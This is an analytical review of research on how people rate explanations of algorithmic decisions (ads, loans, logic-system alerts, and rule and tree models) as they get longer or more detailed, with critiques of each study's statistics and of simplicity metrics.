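Two explanations with equal totals would each be chosen 50% of the time. With the researchers' average part-worth estimates for advertisements, Vero's ranking gets 0.765 for its format, 0.324 for having six features and −0.174 for being specific, which total 0.915. The counterfactual's values for the same three attributes are −0.437, −0.324 and 0.174, which total −0.587. The difference is about 1.50, so a person with average tastes would choose the ranking about 82% of the time.

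Study 1 had 216 participants, recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each answered six questions about advertisements and six about refused loans. Study 2 had 960 participants and covered only loans. Each person answered six questions about one of four situations, in which a bank granted or refused either a small loan for a laptop ($900 to $2,500) or a mortgage ($100,000 to $180,000). Six answers give little information about one person's preferences, so the researchers used a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's part-worths partly from everyone else's answers.

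### Six features against three

In Study 1, the part-worth of six features was 0.324 for advertisements (95% interval 0.165 to 0.482) and 0.461 for refused loans (95% interval 0.310 to 0.639). Part-worths within an attribute sum to zero, so three features had part-worths of −0.324 and −0.461, and the differences between six and three were 0.648 and 0.922. If two explanations differed only in whether they had six features or three, a person with average tastes would choose the one with six about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans.

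These percentages describe an average person. The share of all choices that would go to the longer explanation is somewhat closer to 50%, because people's tastes differ and even someone with a very strong preference can't choose the longer explanation more than 100% of the time.

The table gives the main estimates from both studies. The percentages are calculated from the part-worths.

| Decision explained | Part-worth of six features (95% interval) | Six chosen over three | Part-worth of counterfactual format | Part-worth of specific features |
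|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement (Study 1) | 0.324 (0.165 to 0.482) | 66% | −0.437 | −0.174 |
| Loan refused (Study 1) | 0.461 (0.310 to 0.639) | 72% | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Small loan granted (Study 2) | 0.383 (0.162 to 0.589) | 68% | −0.917 | 0.493 |
| Mortgage granted (Study 2) | 0.350 (0.081 to 0.581) | 67% | −0.996 | 0.483 |
| Small loan refused (Study 2) | 0.034 (−0.130 to 0.184) | 52% | −0.154 | 0.499 |
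| Mortgage refused (Study 2) | 0.283 (0.116 to 0.441) | 64% | 0.023 | 0.661 |

All six estimates favour six features, and five are statistically significant. The exception is the refusal of a small loan for a laptop, where the interval runs from a mild preference for three features (44% choosing six) to a modest preference for six (59%). Ramon and colleagues do not explain this result. Being refused probably does not in itself make applicants want only the main reason, because the mortgage refusals in Study 1 produced the largest preference for six features.

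The exception could also come from the questions. Everyone in a given situation saw the same six questions, each with its own story and features. If the extra features in a few of the laptop questions were dull or implausible, the longer explanations would have done worse for that reason. The intervals account for differences between people but not between stories, so they probably make all six estimates look more precise than they are.

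Users chose the explanation with three more features two times in three, so they preferred the added complexity rather than merely tolerating it. Ramon and colleagues understate this result in their abstract, where they say that users are willing to tolerate some complexity.

### Format and specificity depended on the decision

The preference for more features was fairly stable across decisions, but the other two preferences were not. People disliked counterfactuals as explanations of advertisements and granted loans. For a granted small loan, a two-sided ranking had a part-worth of 0.873 and a counterfactual −0.917, which implies that an average person would choose the ranking over the counterfactual about 86% of the time. The dislike of counterfactuals disappeared for refused loans, where they had the highest part-worth in two of the three cases, although no difference between formats was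 significant.

The researchers had predicted this. They argue that people would rather think about what happened than about what didn't, which counts against counterfactuals in general. But after a refusal, a counterfactual describes how the applicant could have got the loan, while after an approval it only describes how she could have been refused.

The direction reversed for specificity, with people preferring general features for advertisements and particular ones in all five loan cases. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this too, from the theory that people think abstractly about a purchase while it is distant and concretely once they are committed to it. An advertisement usually arrives early, and a loan decision comes after the customer has applied. Ramon and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and loans differ in many other ways. For example, some people may be unsettled by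 a list of the exact websites they have visited, which would also make general features more attractive.

So a designer who relied on people's preference for specific features in loan explanations would choose badly for advertisements. Applying the preference for six features would be less risky, at least between these two settings.

### Why a score that only falls cannot fit

Most of the simplicity scores described earlier get worse as an explanation uses more features. For example, entropy is higher for six features than for three if the features have equal shares. In the advertising questions, however, people valued explanations with six features more than those with three, by 0.648.

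Giving the score less weight doesn't help, because multiplying $s$ by a number between 0 and 1 shrinks the penalty for extra features without removing it. Reversing the sign would rank six features above three, but it would also rank sixty above six, and few people would want sixty in a letter from a bank. If people's preference rises and then falls as features are added, the best number lies between the smallest and largest possible (an interior optimum), whereas a score that moves in only one direction always puts the best number at one end.

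Rosenfeld's penalty comes closer, because it scores three and six features the same under his suggested allowance of seven. That would predict that people choose the six-feature explanation 50% of the time, which is close to the result for refused small loans but too low for the other five cases. His formula can represent indifference to extra features but not a preference for them.

Ramon and colleagues expected the preference to fall eventually because of the limits of short-term memory, but they tested only three and six features, which is too few points to show a peak. If the preference rises to one peak and then declines, we can infer only that the peak is above three features. It could be at four, with six still better than three, or at twelve. In 2024, researchers did report that a middle level of complexity was best for counterfactual explanations.

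A developer who used such a score to pick the explanation that customers would like best would have picked the less popular length in five of the six cases. One could still argue that the scores were meant to stand in for how easily people can take in an explanation, not to predict which one they choose. A list of three features may well be easier to take in than a list of six, and nothing in these two studies contradicts that.

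### What the pairs could not separate

Every question paired a counterfactual with a ranking, one with three features and the other with six. No participant compared two rankings, or two counterfactuals, of different lengths, so the 66% and 72% are predictions about such a choice.

This matters because extra features do different things in the two formats. Six features in a ranking are six reasons for the decision. Six features in a counterfactual are six things that would have had to be different, which a refused applicant may find discouraging. Let $a$ be the value people place on lengthening a counterfactual from three features to six, $b$ the value they place on lengthening a ranking, and $f$ the value of a three-feature counterfactual minus that of a three-feature ranking. Leaving specificity aside, the questions could reveal only two quantities:

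$$\text{long counterfactual} - \text{short ranking} = f + a,$$

$$\text{short counterfactual} - \text{long ranking} = f - b.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $a + b$, but no combination gives $a$ or $b$ separately. The gap of 0.648 for advertisements is the average of $a$ and $b$. People might value longer rankings and longer counterfactuals equally, or they might value a longer ranking at 1.296 and not care how long a counterfactual is. The study is therefore weak evidence against sparsity as a metric for counterfactuals, but reasonable evidence that people like fuller explanations on average across the two formats.

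The participants were also choosing on someone else's behalf. Ramon and colleagues worded the questions this way because not every story would be relevant to every participant. They expected the choices to reflect participants' own preferences, since people tend to assume that others share them. But someone who imagines being Vero has no loan at stake and may choose the answer that looks more thorough. They list this among the study's limitations and call for studies in which people experience the decision themselves.

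One result suggests that the preference for six features was not confined to careful readers. Participants took the cognitive reflection test, which uses three puzzles with tempting wrong answers to measure how readily people stop to think. The researchers thought reflective people might want more features, but found no such relationship in either study. Reflective people did have a stronger preference for specific features in explanations of loans.

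The two studies measured only preference. Ramon and colleagues did not test whether six features helped participants understand the algorithm better, made them trust it more or would have changed how they acted. A refused applicant could prefer the longer list and still be no better at working out what to change.

### Later scenarios and real grades

Later work has compared shorter and longer explanations of loan decisions more directly, though still with invented applicants. Aryal and Keane studied explanations that describe a change that would not have altered the outcome, such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful" (*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, 2026). The longer version added a reason, "as you have a fair credit score". Fifteen people each judged 32 loan decisions and chose the version they thought more useful to the customer. They chose the longer one 69% of the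 time for accepted loans and 80% of the time for rejected ones.

The two versions here had the same format and differed only in the added reason, so the comparison avoids the main problem with the earlier pairs. The differences were highly significant, but the hundreds of choices came from only fifteen people, and another fifteen might have quite different tastes. The sparsity metric that Aryal and Keane use counts only changed features, and the credit score in the added reason stays the same. The preferred and rejected versions therefore get the same sparsity score, and the preferred one would score worse on word count.

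Results for refusals were different in a larger survey of 698 people, conducted in 2022 and reported in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025). Each person read about one decision, such as a bank's refusal to lend a retired woman money for her home, and ranked six explanations of it. Across all the decisions, people gave the highest ratings to the "complete" explanation, which listed every cause. They found it harder to pick out the important information in it, but felt it helped them most to understand the decision. But for the refused loan, people preferred two short explanations, a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had the opposite outcome.

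This agrees with Ramon and colleagues' finding that counterfactuals do better after a refusal, but less well with their finding that people generally want more features even then. The short explanations in the survey also differed from the complete one in kind, because they compared the applicant with someone else or with a different version of herself. People may have liked the comparison and tolerated the brevity.

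The closest evidence on decisions about people's own lives is older and concerns trust instead of preference. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, ran an experiment with 103 online-course students whose classmates had graded their essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless graders. One group saw only the final grade, a second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third received all of this plus the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Kizilcec then combined the students' answers to questions about the grading into a trust score from 0 to 6.

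Among students whose grade was clearly lower than the grade they gave themselves, average trust was 3.02 with the least information, 3.72 with the middle amount and 2.77 with the most. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not vary significantly with the amount of information. Kizilcec describes the result as initial evidence for a bell-shaped relation between transparency and trust, which a score that only rises or only falls with transparency would not capture.

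The evidence for the peak is weak. The study had 103 students across six groups, and the reported tests compare disappointed students with satisfied ones at each level of information. None directly tests whether disappointed students trusted the system more at the middle level than at the other two. The fullest explanation also differed in content, not just amount, because it showed students the individual grades their classmates had given them. Kizilcec suggests that this may have confused them, or turned their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the disappointing grade. If the second suggestion is right, a longer explanation of the procedure that left out the individual grades might not have lowered trust.

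## Explanations of a logic system's alerts: which details help

The advertisement and loan studies varied the number of features in an explanation and treated all features alike, whatever their content. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead varied the type of content. They removed logical steps, general rules or background facts from explanations of alerts about illegal fishing, cyclones and other events, and asked people to rate the resulting explanations.

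The explanations start from the output of Consensus, a program that combines ship-tracking signals, patrol reports and other sources and uses formal logic to draw conclusions from them. It records every step leading to each conclusion in a proof trace. An engineer can use the trace to find faults in the program, but it is too complex for an operator deciding whether to act on an alert.

### From proof to text

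Blom and colleagues turn the trace into a graph with four kinds of node. Told knowledge is what people have reported to the system. Background knowledge is what the system already holds about its subject, such as the boundaries of fishing zones. The other two kinds are inference rules and the inferred knowledge they produce. Arrows run from the premises to the rule and from the rule to the conclusion.

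In one example, the system predicts an eruption of the Alopa volcano. The weather bureau has detected increasingly frequent earthquakes, and local authorities have reported swelling ground and gray steam. The system uses one rule to infer magma intrusions from the swelling ground and another to infer increased steaming activity from the gray steam. It then uses a third rule to infer an imminent eruption from the earthquakes, magma intrusions and increased steaming together.

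Three simplifying rules shorten the graph. Flatten Logic removes steps that only restate or combine facts. Consensus records that the authorities reported swelling, then that there is swelling, and later that the swelling's effects and the other signs all hold at once. Flatten Rules removes the inference rules, so that

$$[P_1, \dots, P_n] \to R \to I \quad \text{becomes} \quad [P_1, \dots, P_n] \to I,$$

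where the $P$s are premises, $R$ is an inference rule and $I$ is what follows from them. It assumes that readers who see the premises and the conclusion can supply the rule themselves. Filter Knowledge removes facts that seem less relevant, most of them background knowledge. After each cut, readers should still be able to reach the conclusion from what remains.

The table shows how the volcano text changes. Participants saw every version except the one with Flatten Logic alone, which follows from the definition of that rule.

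| Simplifying rules applied | Content | Statements | Inference rules in footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three reports, each repeated as a fact; magma; steaming; the three signs combined; eruption | 10 | 3 |
| Flatten Logic | Three reports; magma; steaming; eruption | 6 | 3 |
| Flatten Logic and Flatten Rules | Three reports; magma; steaming | 5 | 0 |
| Flatten Logic and Filter Knowledge | Earthquakes; magma; steaming; eruption | 4 | 1 |
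| All three | Earthquakes; magma; steaming | 3 | 0 |

In this example, Flatten Rules also removed the closing statement that an eruption is imminent, but readers could still see the prediction at the top of the page.

### Ratings of longer and shorter versions

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 111, after excluding those who gave nonsensical answers or took far too little or too much time. The participants imagined being analysts who had to tell their team when the system reached an important conclusion. Each saw six pages that showed a prediction and two explanations side by side. The shorter explanation always came first.

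They rated both explanations from 1 to 7 on five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. The statements were that they understood why the system had made the prediction, and that the explanation was sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. They then said whether the longer explanation contained helpful information that the shorter one lacked.

The study compared nine pairs of versions, each in two scenarios, and 33 to 39 people rated each pair. With five statements per pair, the longer version had the higher average rating in 42 of 45 comparisons.

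Blom and colleagues are inconsistent about which differences are significant. They set the threshold at 0.1 but treat a difference with p = .083 as non-significant, as if the threshold were the usual .05. The longer version did significantly better on all five statements for five of the nine pairs at .05, and for six at 0.1. They report this result for ten of 18 pairs, apparently counting the two scenarios separately although their tests combined them. They also report that three pairs showed no significant difference on any statement, but their appendix gives p = .018 for two statements in one of those pairs. They mention no correction for running 45 tests, so the borderline results deserve little weight. The general preference for longer versions doesn't depend on those results, since 21 of the 45 p-values are below .001.

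### Linking facts, repeating them and stating the obvious

Five of the nine comparisons nearly isolate one kind of content. Each gain below is the longer version's average rating minus the shorter version's, calculated from the figures in the paper. Thunderstorm asthma is an outbreak of asthma attacks during a storm when pollen levels are high.

| What the longer version added | Scenarios | Average gain on five statements | Gain on "satisfying" | Gain on "complete" |
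|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated logic | Blizzard, illegal fishing | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.54 |
| Facts, mostly obvious | Heatwave, location of a yacht | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.29 |
| Facts, mostly evidence | Thunderstorm asthma, volcano | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Inference rules and the final conclusion | Two cases of illegal fishing | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Inference rules alone | Cyclone, thunderstorm asthma | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.64 |

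The last row is the best evidence that linking rules help. The two cyclone texts were identical except for a footnote saying that a category 2 cyclone is likely to cause moderate damage to homes. The asthma texts also differed by one footnote, along with small changes of wording. In the fishing cases, some of the gain may have come from the final conclusion. One participant called a similar text about fog "disjointed" because it listed weather conditions but not what they led to.

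Restating the logic did little to improve the ratings, and 65% of participants who saw it said it added no helpful information. For example, the unshortened blizzard text stated that high winds were forecast, repeated this as an inference, and then combined the winds with the other conditions in three steps. Many participants called such texts repetitive.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a similar problem from decades ago. Early medical programs explained their decisions by translating their rules into English, but some rules existed only to make the program work and could mean little to a doctor. Others made a useful connection without giving a reason for it. For example, Mycin had a rule that an infection may be fungal if the patient lives in the San Joaquin Valley, but its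 model didn't cover how living there causes the infection. Readers valued the cyclone footnote even though it has the same limitation.

Obvious facts also added little. The longer heatwave explanation included the fact that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25 degrees, and the longer explanation of a woman's location at sea included the facts that she was alive and that the Celtic Sea was not. About three quarters of those who rated these pairs said the longer version added nothing helpful.

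Blom and colleagues go further and say that people gave lower ratings to explanations containing common-sense facts. They find this puzzling because earlier research had found that people don't penalise details with no causal bearing on an event. But the average ratings don't show much of a penalty. Ratings on four of the five statements were slightly higher when the common-sense facts were included, and the rating for "satisfying" fell by only 0.06. The evidence for a penalty comes mainly from participants' comments. If there is a penalty, one possible reason, based on Mueller and colleagues' discussion of conversation, is that explaining something people already understand can imply that they don't.

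The same simplifying rule, Filter Knowledge, removed some of the evidence along with these obvious facts. It removed the forecast of high humidity in the asthma scenario, and the reports of swelling ground and gray steam in the volcano scenario. Readers rated the versions with this evidence clearly higher. This explains why restoring both obvious facts and restated logic raised ratings by 1.09, even though restoring obvious facts alone raised them by 0.18 and restated logic alone by 0.07. The comparison with both included the volcano scenario, where the restored facts were the reports of swelling ground and steam.

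Blom and colleagues repeated the study with five people with defence backgrounds. Most rated the longer versions a point or two higher, and they too objected to repetition and trivial steps. One valued the footnote defining illegal fishing, because under that definition the offence "needn't involve any actual fish". A ship could commit it by meeting another vessel to transfer its catch without authorisation. Most of the experts seem to have used the footnotes to confirm what they already believed. Five people are too few for statistical conclusions, but their comments suggest that a rule can be useful even to someone who could have guessed it.

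### What a count of causes leaves out

Blom and colleagues measure complexity by the number of causes in an explanation, a measure called node simplicity. In a count like this, a linking rule adds as much complexity as a repetition. Yet one footnote raised average ratings by 1.25 points in the cyclone and asthma scenarios, while restating the logic added seven statements to the blizzard text and five to the fishing text but raised ratings by an average of only 0.07 points. Blom and colleagues offer complexity matching and Johnson and colleagues' opponent heuristics as explanations for the general preference for longer versions, but these don't obviously predict this difference either.

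Two versions in the volcano table have five items each, counting statements and footnotes, so the number of items doesn't show which is better. One includes the local reports but no inference rules, and the other includes the rule that connects the signs to an eruption. Participants compared the same two types of version for fog and a cyclone, and rated the one with the rule 0.62 points higher on average. But the differences on individual statements were at best borderline significant, and one participant preferred the cyclone text without the rule because it gave the wind speed expected at landfall.

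*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* compared node simplicity with the number of unexplained causes in four experiments and found that people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes. Counting only those causes doesn't solve the problem here, because every version of the volcano text has three. In the longest version, they are the three reports. When Filter Knowledge removes the reports of swelling and steam, magma and steaming activity become unexplained and take their place. The count correctly leaves out repetition, but it also leaves out the linking rules.

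A developer could instead remove each statement in turn and check whether the conclusion still follows. This would identify restatements as unnecessary and keep the linking rules. But it would also keep the fact that 35 is greater than 25, which a formal proof needs but a human reader doesn't. A metric needs some assumption about what the reader knows to score obvious facts correctly.

Later evidence also suggests that the reader's beliefs matter. In about a fifth of the responses to Ahn and Alikhani's survey, people explained their preference by saying that an explanation mentioned a feature they considered critical or unnecessary. The researchers think these judgements depend partly on prior knowledge and may vary with how much professional knowledge a decision requires.

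### Does seeing both versions favour the longer one?

Blom and colleagues always showed participants a longer and a shorter explanation together, which could itself have made the longer one more attractive. Mueller and colleagues report that people tend to prefer complex explanations "if they can see and compare both forms", citing *Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events* (Klein, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2014). In its three experiments, college students assessed explanations of the US economic collapse of 2007–2008 and the US military's sudden success in Iraq in 2007. They preferred complex explanations when they could compare them with simple ones, but the preference for simple explanations increased when they couldn't.

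Malaysian students of Chinese ethnicity preferred complex explanations more strongly than American students did, but this difference disappeared when participants could not compare explanations.

Blom and colleagues' procedure may have drawn even more attention to the added content, because after the first page participants could expect to be asked whether the second explanation contained something helpful that the first lacked. In a separate check with 35 people, the order of the explanations did not affect the preference for complexity, but those people also saw both versions.

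An operator who receives an alert would normally see only one explanation, so the preference for longer ones might be weaker in practice. But it might not disappear, since people in the Reddit study gave higher ratings to answers with more causes even though each person saw only one version of an answer. The side-by-side display is also unlikely to be the reason one footnote improved ratings more than seven restatements did, because participants saw both kinds of addition in the same way.

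Comparison may still have exaggerated that difference. Readers notice a missing rule more easily when the neighbouring text includes it, and a repetition more easily when the neighbouring text omits it. *Why More Text is (Often) Better* (2022), a study of chart annotations, gives some support for the second effect. Of 200 readers who commented on their rankings of charts, 51 gave redundant annotations as a main reason for ranking a chart lower. Forty-three did so for a set that encouraged close comparison of the annotations, and 13 did so for a set that also let them compare charts with plain text.

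### Ratings without a decision

The participants imagined being analysts but did not have to decide whether an alert was correct. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Their results give two reasons to think this difference matters.

Repetition can make an explanation seem more complete. Restating the logic raised the average rating for "complete" from 5.35 to 5.89, and for "sufficient detail" from 5.51 to 5.89, although it told readers nothing new. The paper overlooks these two differences (both p = .018). The average for "satisfying" fell from 5.57 to 5.14, which was not significant. In seven of the nine pairs, "complete" showed the largest gain of the five statements. Averaging the five ratings would therefore give the longer versions some credit for merely looking thorough.

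People also gave high ratings to explanations with gaps in their reasoning. According to the footnote on thunderstorm asthma, the risk is high when there is lightning, a lot of pollen and high humidity. But Filter Knowledge had removed the humidity forecast, so the text established only two of the three conditions. The cyclone text gave the category for a wind speed of 130 km/h without saying that this cyclone's winds would reach that speed. Participants still rated these two texts an average of 6.15 out of 7 for completeness.

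The asthma footnote could be useful to an analyst because it reveals the gap. An analyst who read it carefully would know to check the humidity before passing on the warning, and might not otherwise realise that humidity mattered. The ratings don't show whether participants noticed the gap. To find out, researchers could give analysts some alerts that meet every condition and others that lack one, and count how many faulty alerts they catch with and without the footnotes.

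## Rules and decision trees: when the longer model is preferred

The footnote on thunderstorm asthma was an if-then rule with three conditions and one conclusion. Computers can learn rules like this from data. A program given records of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous might find that those with a foul odour are always poisonous. Some models consist entirely of such rules, so people can read the model itself instead of a separate explanation of it.

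A decision tree arranges rules as a series of questions. The reader starts at the top and answers one question at each branch until they reach a leaf, which gives the output. Each path from the top to a leaf is a rule whose conditions are the answers along the way. A tree therefore has as many rules as leaves, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out, and its depth is the largest number of conditions anyone has to check for a single case.

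### How size came to stand for comprehensibility

Keeping these models small helps them classify new cases, whether or not anyone reads them. Without a preference for short rules, a program could match its data perfectly by writing one very detailed rule for each mushroom it has seen, but those rules would be useless for new mushrooms. Short rules also tend to cover more cases, which gives a more reliable estimate of how often they are right.

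Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, argue that researchers took for granted that shorter rules are easier to understand. For example, Cano and colleagues tried to maximise comprehensibility in a 2013 algorithm by using as few rules and conditions as possible. Yet in 2000 Pazzani had written that no study showed that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow a counterexample from Munroe. Few drivers could follow the short instruction to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents.

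The size of a model depends on what one counts. Fürnkranz and colleagues print two lists of rules that each pick out 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The first list has 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, and the second has 7 rules with 35 conditions, so the second is simpler only if one counts rules. A long rule can also cover many cases. The first rule in the second list has five conditions, including a white veil and a single ring, yet it covers 2,192 mushrooms, slightly more than the 2,160 that have a foul odour.

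Researchers still use size in this way. *Literati* (2026), which presents a method for building trees, ties their interpretability to their depth and number of leaves. On one dataset, its trees needed only 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40, but used more complicated tests at each branch. Counting leaves doesn't capture how much harder those tests are to read. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) also uses the number of leaves and the length of paths as proxies, but warns that neither alone establishes human interpretability.

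### Users' ratings and users' mistakes

In 1993, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because the rules were too short. The experts preferred explanations that gave every attribute a weight and separated the attributes that supported a conclusion from those that counted against it.

In 2011 Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare pairs of models that six algorithms had learned from two datasets. One dataset, Labor, was about employment contracts, which the researchers expected the students to know something about. The students probably knew less about the subject of the other, Contact Lenses. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students found larger models easier to understand for Labor and smaller ones easier for Contact Lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and attributes may help people who know the subject follow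 a decision, but may make it harder for people who don't.

This explanation is plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it, since they differ in more than familiarity. The algorithms also produced different kinds of model, so the students were not comparing size alone. The students only said which model they found more understandable and did not have to show that they understood it.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) measured how well people could use models of different sizes. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, people answered less accurately, took longer and felt less confident as the models grew. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that smaller models tend to be more comprehensible and proposed that models stop being useful beyond a certain complexity. But the relation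 was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether participants knew the subject, so unfamiliarity could have caused some of their difficulty.

Piltaver and colleagues later found a clear relation between a tree's size and its comprehensibility in *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016). They timed people on tasks such as classifying a case with the tree or explaining its output. Lage and colleagues have since run response-time experiments on rule sets.

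In a 2014 position paper, Freitas argued that size alone is a poor measure of comprehensibility. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018), the main objection is that size does not reflect what a model means. Like entropy and the Gini index, size stays the same if a refusal becomes an approval. But experts often know which direction an effect should go in, and Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that they accept rules more readily when the rules are consistent with this knowledge.

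### Believing a rule and using it

These studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Comprehensibility is therefore a form of task performance, while plausibility is closer to preference.

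A rule can be easy to apply but hard to believe, or the reverse. In one of their examples, a model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone could use it without making a mistake, but nobody would believe it. A mushroom forager may find a rule with five conditions more convincing than one that mentions only a foul odour, but she has to check all five. If she judges each condition correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she will get all five right only 77% of the time.

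Huysmans and colleagues' finding about accuracy concerns comprehensibility in this sense. Kononenko's doctors could presumably follow the short rules but didn't accept them, so they were judging plausibility. It is less clear whether Allahyari and Lavesson's students were judging comprehensibility or plausibility. They were asked about understanding, but people may find a model that fits what they already know easier to understand simply because they believe it.

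Whether people prefer a longer rule also depends on what they want to do with it. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant at the zoo, but someone who had never seen one would learn more from a list that included its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of customer profiling, where a company may want to know everything its best customers have in common, not just the one attribute that separates them from other customers.

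### Crowd judgements of longer rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility directly by showing online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada pairs of rules that a computer had learned, one usually longer than the other. The rules predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, a city has a high quality of living, a country has many traffic accidents or a film has good ratings. They chose topics that people could understand but were unlikely to know well enough to tell which rule was right.

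Under the longer rule in one pair, a mushroom was edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print. The shorter rule required only that it smell of anise. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. In most pairs, the two rules had similar confidence (how often a rule is right when its conditions hold) and similar support (how many cases it gets right). Participants did not see either number.

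The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation between the difference in length and people's preferences. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that people tended to prefer longer rules. The last column comes from a second experiment with an extra test, described below.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgements | τ | τ with a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 (p < .001) | 0.28 (p < .001) |
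| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 (p = .002) | −0.03 (p = .62) |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (p = .23) | not reported |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (p = .84) | not reported |

People preferred longer rules for two of the four topics and had no clear preference for the other two. Shorter rules did not do significantly better for any topic, which is a problem for using length to predict which rules people will accept.

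The evidence that people prefer longer rules is weaker than the p-values suggest. The strongest result comes from only ten pairs of mushroom rules, which 84 people judged. The researchers treated all 250 judgements as independent, although many came from the same person and all concerned the same ten pairs. A few longer rules that happened to mention important-sounding features could produce much of the correlation.

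Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other workers to rate how relevant each mushroom feature was to whether a mushroom is poisonous. People tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant feature was rated higher (τ = 0.27), but not the rule with the higher average rating (τ = −0.11). A longer rule has more chances to include a feature that seems important, so people may have been responding to that feature and not to length itself.

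*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) reports an exploratory study in which 73 people judged solutions to combinatorial problems. Their preferences were significantly related to the solutions' complexity. But judging a rule differs from judging an optimal solution, because a rule describes a pattern in data that may turn out to be false, so people also have to consider whether to believe it.

### The conjunction fallacy

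A preference for longer rules could be a mistake. Kliegr and colleagues review twenty cognitive biases that might affect how people judge rules, and several of them would favour longer ones. The best known is the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations, and 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A common explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and the longer description sounds more like Linda.

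Longer rules look similar, since they also join more things with "and". But the extra detail is in a different place. If $L$ is the description of Linda, $T$ is that she is a bank teller and $F$ is that she is a feminist, then

$$P(T \text{ and } F \mid L) \le P(T \mid L).$$

Adding to the claim about her while the description stays the same can only make the claim less probable. A longer rule keeps its conclusion $C$ but adds a condition $B$ to an existing condition $A$, so either $P(C \mid A)$ or $P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$ can be larger.

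Suppose a bank has records of 100 borrowers who missed a payment ($A$), and 70 of them later defaulted ($C$). Forty of the 100 also had large debts ($B$), and 38 of those 40 defaulted.

| Rule | Borrowers covered | Right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then C | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| If A and B then C | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| If A and not B then C | 60 | 32 | 53% |
| If A then C and D | 100 | at most 70 | at most 70% |

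The longer rule "if A and B then C" covers fewer borrowers than the shorter rule but is right far more often. The shorter rule combines a group in which almost everyone defaulted with one in which only about half did. The extra condition separates the two groups, so a loan officer who finds the longer rule more believable is correct.

The third rule has the same number of conditions as the second but is right only 53% of the time. So an extra condition makes a rule more reliable only if the conclusion is more common when that condition holds. The last rule adds a claim, $D$, to the conclusion, as in the Linda problem. $D$ might be that the borrower also loses her job. This rule can't be right more than 70 times, because it is wrong whenever the borrower doesn't default.

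Kliegr and colleagues also note that more conditions generally let a rule pick out a purer group of cases. But in discussing another bias, they compare rules whose conditions each hold independently with probability 0.8. Three such conditions all hold 51% of the time and two both hold 64% of the time, so Kliegr and colleagues call the longer rule considerably less likely. These percentages are how often each rule applies, not how often its conclusion is correct when it applies. Someone who overlooked the longer rule's lower probability would be wrong about its coverage, but could still be right to trust its conclusion.

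### Small samples and the word "and"

The bank example has enough borrowers to make the difference convincing. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate (Wilson's method) runs from about 60% to 78% for the shorter rule and from 83% to 99% for the longer one. If the longer rule had instead been right in 4 cases out of 4, its confidence would be 100%, but the interval would start at 51%, so it could easily be less reliable than the shorter rule. This risk is greater when a program has tried thousands of combinations of conditions, because some will have a perfect record by luck.

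People don't seem to consider how many cases a rule's confidence is based on. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave participants the confidence and support of each film rule. Participants tended to prefer rules with higher confidence (τ = 0.24, p < .001), but support had no significant effect (τ = −0.08, p = .36). One pair of rules predicted that films would have bad ratings. The shorter rule covered English-language films and was right for 518 of 995, or 52%. The longer rule covered only the English-language films released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. Choosing the longer rule for its extra percentage point would be a mistake, because with only 55 films its true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 65%.

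Longer rules often have higher confidence and lower support, so people who look only at confidence will tend to favour them. To counter this, Kliegr and colleagues recommend presenting support as a number of cases instead of as a percentage of the dataset.

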